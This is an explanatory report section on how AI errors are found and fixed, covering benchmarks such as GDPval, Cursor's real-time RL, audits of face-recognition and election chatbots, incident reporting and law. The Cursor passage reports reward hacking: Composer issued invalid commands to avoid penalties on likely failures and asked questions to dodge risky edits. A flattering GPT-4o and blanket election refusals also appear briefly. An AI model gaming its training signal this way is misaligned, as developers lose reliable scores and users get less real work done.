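The model people use on Claude also tends to vary by subject. In February 2026, Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, handled 34% of software developers' tasks on Claude.ai but only 12% of tutors' tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Among paying users, it handled 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. This much smaller gap suggests that many students and teachers got a weaker model because they had free accounts. They may still encounter an error after Anthropic has corrected it in its best model.

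### How OpenAI chose 44 occupations

Developers use tests to find errors and to check whether a new model makes fewer, so the choice of test affects which errors they see. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product. It measures how well models do the work of 44 occupations.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. Total wages depend on both the number of workers and their pay, so a million people earning $30,000 count as much as 300,000 earning $100,000.

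This method selected lawyers, software developers, nurses, pharmacists, concierges and private detectives, but not teachers or farmers. Farming isn't one of the nine sectors, and much of it is physical work, which the test excludes. The test also excludes work that requires talking to other people or using a company's own software.

GDPval is based on GDP, which doesn't count children's homework or most unpaid household work, such as a parent's care for a sick child. It therefore misses much of what people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan use ChatGPT for. GDPval does include healthcare, but its tasks are professional ones. A typical task might ask for a nursing care plan, and doing well on it doesn't show that a model can answer a worried parent who doesn't know which details matter.

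OpenAI built GDPval to track how well models do economically valuable work before the effects show up in economic statistics. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI also says it wants to communicate how AI can help people in the real world. Choosing occupations by wages makes sense for estimating economic effects. OpenAI didn't present the list as a ranking of whose needs matter most, and it plans to add more occupations.

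Once developers have a test, they can train models to do better on it. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT‑5 further training to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and it did. In *Enterprise signals*, the company credits "targeted efforts" on tests such as GDPval with helping models do more office work. So OpenAI's choice of which occupations to measure has also influenced what it improves.

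GDPval also shows how a test can expose a small fault that developers then correct. More than half of the PDF files GPT‑5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, which eliminated the squares and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median US wage for the occupation. Half of the tasks were worth more than $147, and the least valuable was worth $8.53. If a farming adviser in northern Nigeria earned $2 an hour and spent five hours preparing a planting plan, the same method would value the plan at $10, close to the bottom of the range, even if a family's harvest depended on it. A measure based on wages therefore gives a low value to work in a poor country.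 The dollar values don't affect a model's main score, which counts how often experts prefer its work to a person's.

Other recent tests also start from paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses projects from online freelance markets, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) matches its computer tasks to occupations and estimates their contribution to GDP. *JobBench* (2026) criticises selecting tasks by economic value and instead tests the work that experts most want to hand over to AI. This gives workers more say in what gets tested, though someone still has to choose which workers to ask.

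A company can also choose subjects for other reasons. OpenAI's IndQA, for example, covers food, literature and religion in Indian languages. A test of farming advice could use GDPval's methods but select occupations by how many people do them. Agronomists would write tasks from real cases in their own region and compare a model's advice with another expert's. For small traders, the tasks might involve pricing stock or keeping accounts on a phone. Such tests would influence companies most if developers reported scores at each release, because users could then see which models had improved.

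### Most tests of AI agents involve programming

The choice of subjects in many tests doesn't track wages. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 tests of AI agents to US occupations. The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Few tasks came from other fields that involve a lot of computer work.

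| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Test writers gave little attention to either well-paid management and legal work or low-paid personal care work. Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience matters more than pay, because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and have results that are easy to verify.

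The study covers tests, many of which come from universities, so it may not reflect how companies spend their own money. It also compares the tests only with the US labour market. The mismatch would probably be greater in a country where most people farm or trade informally.

### Corrections every few hours

Errors in coding are probably found and fixed faster than errors in any other major use of AI. Programmers keep using the same tool, accept or reject what it writes, and often discover within minutes that something doesn't work. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives them many more chances to find faults than someone who asks about malaria once.

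Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described how it trains models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simplified version of the training gives the model 0.75 points when a programmer accepts a suggestion, takes away 0.25 points when the programmer rejects it, and gives nothing when the model makes no suggestion. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept,

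expected points from suggesting = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual scoring also accounts for the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further edits.

Cursor's Tab model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would still accept about 25 but reject about 54 instead of 75.

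Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current model, turns users' reactions into scores, and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version for any decline before releasing it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole process takes about five hours. OpenAI, by comparison, took three days to make its first change to the flattering version of GPT‑4o.

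In a live comparison, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in users' code after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and the improvements in quality are modest. An edit can also stay in a program because nobody noticed it was wrong. But a company that can make small improvements several times a day may improve its product a great deal over a year.

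Fast feedback also lets a model learn bad habits quickly. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which Composer used an invalid command, for example when trying to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by penalising those commands. Composer also began asking questions to put off risky edits, since the scoring didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring again.

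Cursor is also exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations and kinds of work. A company with many programmers could then get a model that learns from its staff's corrections. A farmer who asks a few questions each season can't provide that much feedback, and neither can most people who consult a chatbot about health or school.

### Money, or answers that are cheap to check?

Coding brings in a lot of money, but it is also unusually easy to check, because a program can test the results. OpenAI says software moved ahead of other work because existing code gives an agent the context it needs, tests make the results easier to verify, and better coding speeds up AI research. It doesn't mention revenue as a reason, though a company might not say so if it were one.

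Comparing coding with other subjects helps to separate the two explanations.

| | Earns a lot | Earns little directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Coding | Mathematics |
| Costly to check | Law, management | Farming advice, help with a family problem |

Models have also become very good at mathematics, even though few customers pay for proofs. We would expect this if ease of checking matters more than revenue. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one or check every step of a formal proof, so a developer can train on a huge number of problems without paying people to grade each attempt. But mathematics doesn't fully separate ease of checking from revenue, because success in it is good publicity and developers may hope that better mathematical reasoning will also help with work that customers pay for.

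Students in poorer countries may benefit from improvements that AI companies made for other reasons. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics dominated the coursework conversations in all four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied. Companies have improved their models' algebra, which helps a student in Lagos who asks about it. A student writing about Nigerian history is less likely to benefit, because essays are harder to grade automatically and models contain less information about poorer countries.

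Law and management also support the checking explanation. Both pay well, but they had few tests. OpenAI acknowledges that progress has been slower in general office work than in software, and attributes this to tasks that provide too little context, are hard to specify and lack clear criteria for a good result.

Some qualities that make a coding tool useful are also hard to check. Cursor reports improving how its later model, Composer 2.5, communicates and how much effort it puts into a task. These qualities matter to people who use the tool all day, so revenue could explain why a company works on them even though existing tests measure them poorly.

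Companies can also pay to make a subject easier to check. To grade one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. Each took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work if experts made the comparisons separately. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with one another (71%). A company is more likely to spend that much on checking office work that large customers will pay for than on checking advice to farmers who pay nothing.

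OpenAI's business customers now use agents for much more than code. Between February and June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Legal and sales teams probably started with very few users, and growth in use doesn't prove that the answers improved. Still, the growth shows that hard-to-check work can become a large use of AI within months.

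Coding probably improved first because its results are easy to check, while revenue helps explain which harder subjects companies worked on next. Farming advice brings in little revenue and is hard to check, since the result may depend on the weather and only become clear after a harvest.

A malaria dose is easier to check than a legal brief, because national treatment guidelines give the right amount for a child's weight and a program could compare a model's figure with it. A person would still have to judge the rest of the advice, but the difficulty of checking is a poor reason to leave a wrong dose uncorrected.

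## How errors get fixed when customers do not pay for it

When an error costs a company little revenue, people outside the company can still find it through public audits and reporting channels, pay for part of the repair with public or charitable money, or make it embarrassing or illegal to ignore. The clearest measured success has been with software that analyses faces.

### Naming companies in public

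In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, used pictures of members of parliament, 46% of whom had darker skin. In some widely used collections of faces, that share was as low as about 5%. The services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In December 2017 they sent the companies the paper with no company named in it, and they published the names in February 2018.

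In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference in error rates between the groups each service handled worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
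| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. These gains do not seem to have come at other groups' expense, since overall error rates also fell by 6 to 8 points. The researchers found the fault and the companies paid to repair it. Naming three competitors together probably helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than its rivals.

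The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it appears in the table. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini also picked them deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting its technology to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos knew about the problem and still had a large gap, which suggests that knowing about a fault isn't always enough to get it fixed. But five companies are too few to separate the effect of being named from other differences between them.

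IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% in the second test. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with a confidence score of at least 99%.

### Chatbots that learned to refuse

The closest equivalents for language models concern elections. After Democracy Reporting International published an audit in April 2024, Google had Gemini refuse election questions in ten European languages. *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, the group's retest six weeks after the audit, put five questions to each chatbot in each language. It also covered how Microsoft and OpenAI had responded to the audit.

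Microsoft's Copilot gave wrong or partly wrong answers to 11 of 50 questions, down from 21 in the first study. But it answered only 30 of the questions, so more than a third of its answers contained errors. It refused everything in English and Portuguese but only some questions in other languages. In German, it took the deadline for contesting the result from an article about electing staff representatives in companies. OpenAI's two models almost never refused and gave 14 and 12 wrong or partly wrong answers.

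The three companies competed for the same users and faced the same publicity, but only one dealt with the problem in all ten languages. Democracy Reporting International considers Gemini's refusals better than wrong information.

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes a similar test in German. The group told the companies about errors concerning two state elections held on 1 September 2024, then checked how the chatbots handled another state's election three weeks later. The share of questions Copilot blocked rose from about 35% to about 80%, but it was as low as 2% for some topics involving parties or candidates. The other companies' models showed no change.

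Gemini's website blocked election questions very effectively, but the version for developers did not. Before the September elections, 45% to 60% of the developer version's answers were inaccurate. A charity that built a voting guide on it would have had none of the protection Google gave users of the website.

Audits may not be the only reason some safeguards appeared. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reports that Microsoft and Google introduced them after outside investigations and a request for information from the European Commission. By July 2024, Gemini was blocking election questions 98% of the time and Copilot 50%, according to the group's summary, *Chatbots* (2024), which also found significant differences between languages.

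Publishing evidence of a bias doesn't reliably remove it, either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable bias in how recent open-weight models assessed pain, although earlier models had shown unequal treatment. Nobody has shown that audits caused the improvement. Prejudice against African American English has lasted longer. Two years after researchers had reported the problem, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models rated text in the dialect as less professional and its writers as less educated.

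### Paying for what the market leaves out

A funder can make a repair happen without paying its full cost. In the invented example of the fertiliser error, the company fell $200,000 short of recovering its costs in the first year. A grant slightly larger than that would make the repair profitable, and the repair would be worth far more than the grant to the farmers. The funder would need to be sure that the company wasn't going to fix the error anyway, and would need a test to show that the error had been fixed.

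Public money can also pay for feedback data, as it does for the French votes on Compar:IA. More votes make it easier to tell which model French speakers prefer, but they don't show that any developer has used them to improve a model's French.

Governments can also fund their own models. Apertus, an open-weight model from Swiss public institutions, averaged 16.0 out of 100 across the 30 languages that Hakimov and colleagues tested, and scored 2.3 in Maltese. GPT‑5.4 averaged 88.8. The version of Apertus they tested has 8 billion parameters, fewer than any other model in the study, so a larger one might do much better. They left out EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, which have European Union funding, because each model took two to four days to test. It is therefore still unclear how well Europe's publicly funded models serve its smaller languages.

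Hakimov and colleagues argue that languages like Maltese need public funding because the market gives companies too little reason to serve them. Their results weaken this argument, since GPT‑5.4 does as well in Maltese as in English. They argue more convincingly that the Maltese depend on companies that can raise prices or withdraw a model, because every model tested that works well in Maltese is closed and American.

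Public text would probably help open-weight models more than commercial ones, whose scores were almost unrelated to how much public text a language has. But if Malta paid to release its broadcast archives, OpenAI could use them too without sharing the cost.

Researchers and volunteers have also built resources for neglected languages. Masakhane, a network of researchers, works on African languages, and AI4Bharat, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, works on Indian ones. Both publish data and tests. Companies rarely list everything they train on, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model was trained on such data. It is easier to tell when a company uses a test, because it may publish the score. OpenAI worked with outside researchers to test GPT‑4o in African languages, which shows that outside experts can at least contribute to a company's checks. It is unknown whether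 those scores led to any repairs.

### Reporting a flaw from outside

A nurse in Kano who sees three children with the same wrong dose can't report the pattern through ChatGPT's feedback buttons. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) examined 12 other reporting systems, run by AI companies, security agencies and groups that collect reports of AI failures. Even many AI researchers didn't know these systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously.

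In the survey, Anthropic's and Google's forms were for vulnerabilities, the kind of weakness security experts look for. A wrong dose given in Hausa doesn't obviously qualify. OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents. If several companies' models made the same mistake, the nurse would have to report it to each company separately, because there is little evidence that they share reports with each other.

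Longpre and colleagues propose a single form for reporting any kind of flaw. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but people can add details that engineers need to reproduce the flaw, such as the model's version and how they accessed it. The system then suggests where to send the report and can deliver it to several companies and databases at once.

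The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try early versions of the form. It has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or more repairs. The people it consulted were mostly in North America and Europe, so the form might not suit users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Kano.

A company would find it harder to dismiss 30 similar reports of a wrong dose from northern Nigeria as a fluke than a single report. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports from the public and combining them over time to evaluate a system. Anyone doing this would have to correct for differences in how readily people complain, as researchers did with reports of fallen trees in New York.

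### Whose incidents reach the databases

Several public databases already collect AI failures, mostly from news reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a case is included only if someone notices the harm and recognises that AI caused it, and the database's editors then come across the report and decide that it fits. Disadvantages compound across these steps, so if a Nigerian case is half as likely as an American one to pass each of the four, it is only a sixteenth as likely to be included.

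The databases cover some countries far more than others. In May 2024, AIAAIC, one of the largest, listed 905 incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that 46.9% of them were linked to the United States, 6.5% to Britain and 2.3% to India. That is about 20 times as many for the United States as for India, or roughly 80 times as many per person. AIAAIC sometimes lists the country where an incident began rather than where it did harm, so the number of American AI companies explains part of the gap.

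Another large collection, the AI Incident Database, had 657 incidents at the time. Four people had submitted about half of them, and the most common sources were British and American news outlets such as *The Guardian*. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that these two databases and the one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, depend mainly on English-language sources. They also favour sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly, so someone who gets slightly worse health advice for years is unlikely to appear in any of them.

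An audit can get errors in neglected languages recorded in an incident database. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation About European Elections* (2024) is based on Democracy Reporting International's first study, which covered languages such as Lithuanian and Greek. The errors were recorded as an incident because researchers looked for them and the press reported what they found.

There is little sign that recording an error in a database leads to its repair. By March 2025, the AI Incident Database had 962 incidents, and its editors had marked reports as responses to 48 of them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 97% of these reports were not official statements from the company responsible. The rest promised to learn from the incident but didn't explain what would change. Companies may fix faults without announcing it, so these figures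 don't show how many repairs took place.

Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get more thorough responses than individual users. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation, but gave the public a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. If this pattern is general, reporting channels may reproduce some of the advantages that large customers already have.

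### What the law requires

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by language or dialect, so it could miss a tool's bias against African American English. The law also doesn't require employers to fix any bias the audit finds. The employer pays for the audit, and the company that made the underlying model may not have to do anything.

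An audit result counts for up to a year under the New York law, but it can also go out of date before then. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five companies to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Founders from elite universities got more money every time. But of the four models in the original audit, two had been retired within a year and a third was no longer available in the same way. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for elite founders had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The replacement models had the same bias to different degrees.

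AI companies promised between zero and six months' notice of model changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than promised. Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of on a fixed date, and labeling every answer with the model version that produced it. Both steps would help outsiders tell whether a company had undone an earlier fix.

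Duties to report incidents cover much less. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gives Maltese speakers slightly less complete answers than English speakers. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be assessed before sale and monitored afterwards, but neither duty is a general requirement that chatbots work equally well in every language.

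The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the closest thing to a right to equal service. As Hakimov and colleagues point out, anyone may write to the EU's institutions in one of the languages of its treaties and must get an answer in the same language. This right covers Maltese and Irish despite their small markets. But it binds the institutions, not AI companies, and sets no standard for the quality of the answer.

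Public purchasing could turn that right into pressure on developers. An EU institution that wanted a chatbot to answer letters could refuse to buy one until the seller had shown that it worked in each language. Taxpayers would pay for this through the contract price, and speakers of a small language would gain some of the influence that a large customer has. A hospital authority in Nigeria could do the same for Hausa, though the seller might decide the contract wasn't worth the work.

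Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, argues more broadly that international human rights law gives governments duties, and AI companies responsibilities, towards speakers of languages that digital technology neglects. This is a reason to pass laws, but it doesn't give regulators a standard for testing a model. The countries with the most users also don't necessarily have the most rules. India, for example, had no comprehensive AI law in 2025 and no clear plan for one, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025).

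### Can companies train for the test?

Once a company knows how outsiders will test its model, it can improve the score without improving much else. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) warn that a developer could train a model on reworded test questions and still pass an audit designed to catch this. They advise treating any questions researchers have published as already used.

Real improvements can also be narrow. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their software's guesses about whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. In 2019, a US government institute tested 189 programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

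Auditors can reduce the problem by keeping their questions secret and writing new ones for each round. Raji and Buolamwini had not given their photographs to any company before the second test, so the named companies couldn't have memorised them. Training for the test may also be less common than critics fear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote new questions to match those in a public test. Many of the leading models did about as well on the new questions, though some did worse, especially those more likely to recite the public ones word for word.

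Sometimes training for the test is what users need. Suppose a test covered every malaria dose in Nigeria's treatment guidelines, in Hausa, for every weight of child. A company that trained its model to pass would have corrected the doses, whatever its motive. The test would also have to reward useful answers, or the company could pass by refusing to answer, as Google did with questions about elections. A test like this wouldn't work for advice about family quarrels, because it couldn't include every quarrel.

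### Which step each route repairs

| Route | Who finds the error | Who has to act | Who pays | Step it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit | Researchers and campaigners | The AI company | The auditor's funders for the test, the company for the repair | Noticing the error and choosing to fix it |
| Public or charitable funding | Experts hired by the funder, or volunteers | Any developer that uses the work | Taxpayers and donors | Producing the correction |
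| Reporting channel | Users and outside researchers | The company that gets the report | Whoever runs the channel, and people who report for free | Getting evidence to the company |
| Law and public purchasing | Auditors and public buyers | Employers, sellers or AI companies | Employers and taxpayers | Choosing to fix the error and checking again |

The evidence that audits can change a product is the strongest, but the change measured in chatbots was mostly an increase in refusals. The evidence for reporting channels is the weakest, though they are the only route discussed here that is open to a nurse who notices a problem but has no money or research team. The restrictions on training also don't apply to reports and test questions that outsiders send to a company, because the outsiders choose to share them.

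The routes would work best together to fix the wrong dose in Hausa. A charity could pay clinicians who speak Hausa to write the test, and auditors could publish each company's results whenever it released a new model. New questions could come from nurses' reports, and a Nigerian hospital authority could buy only from companies that passed. The developer of a closed model would still have to agree to make the correction. A university in Kano could correct an open-weight model without permission, but families would benefit only if the services they use adopted the corrected version.
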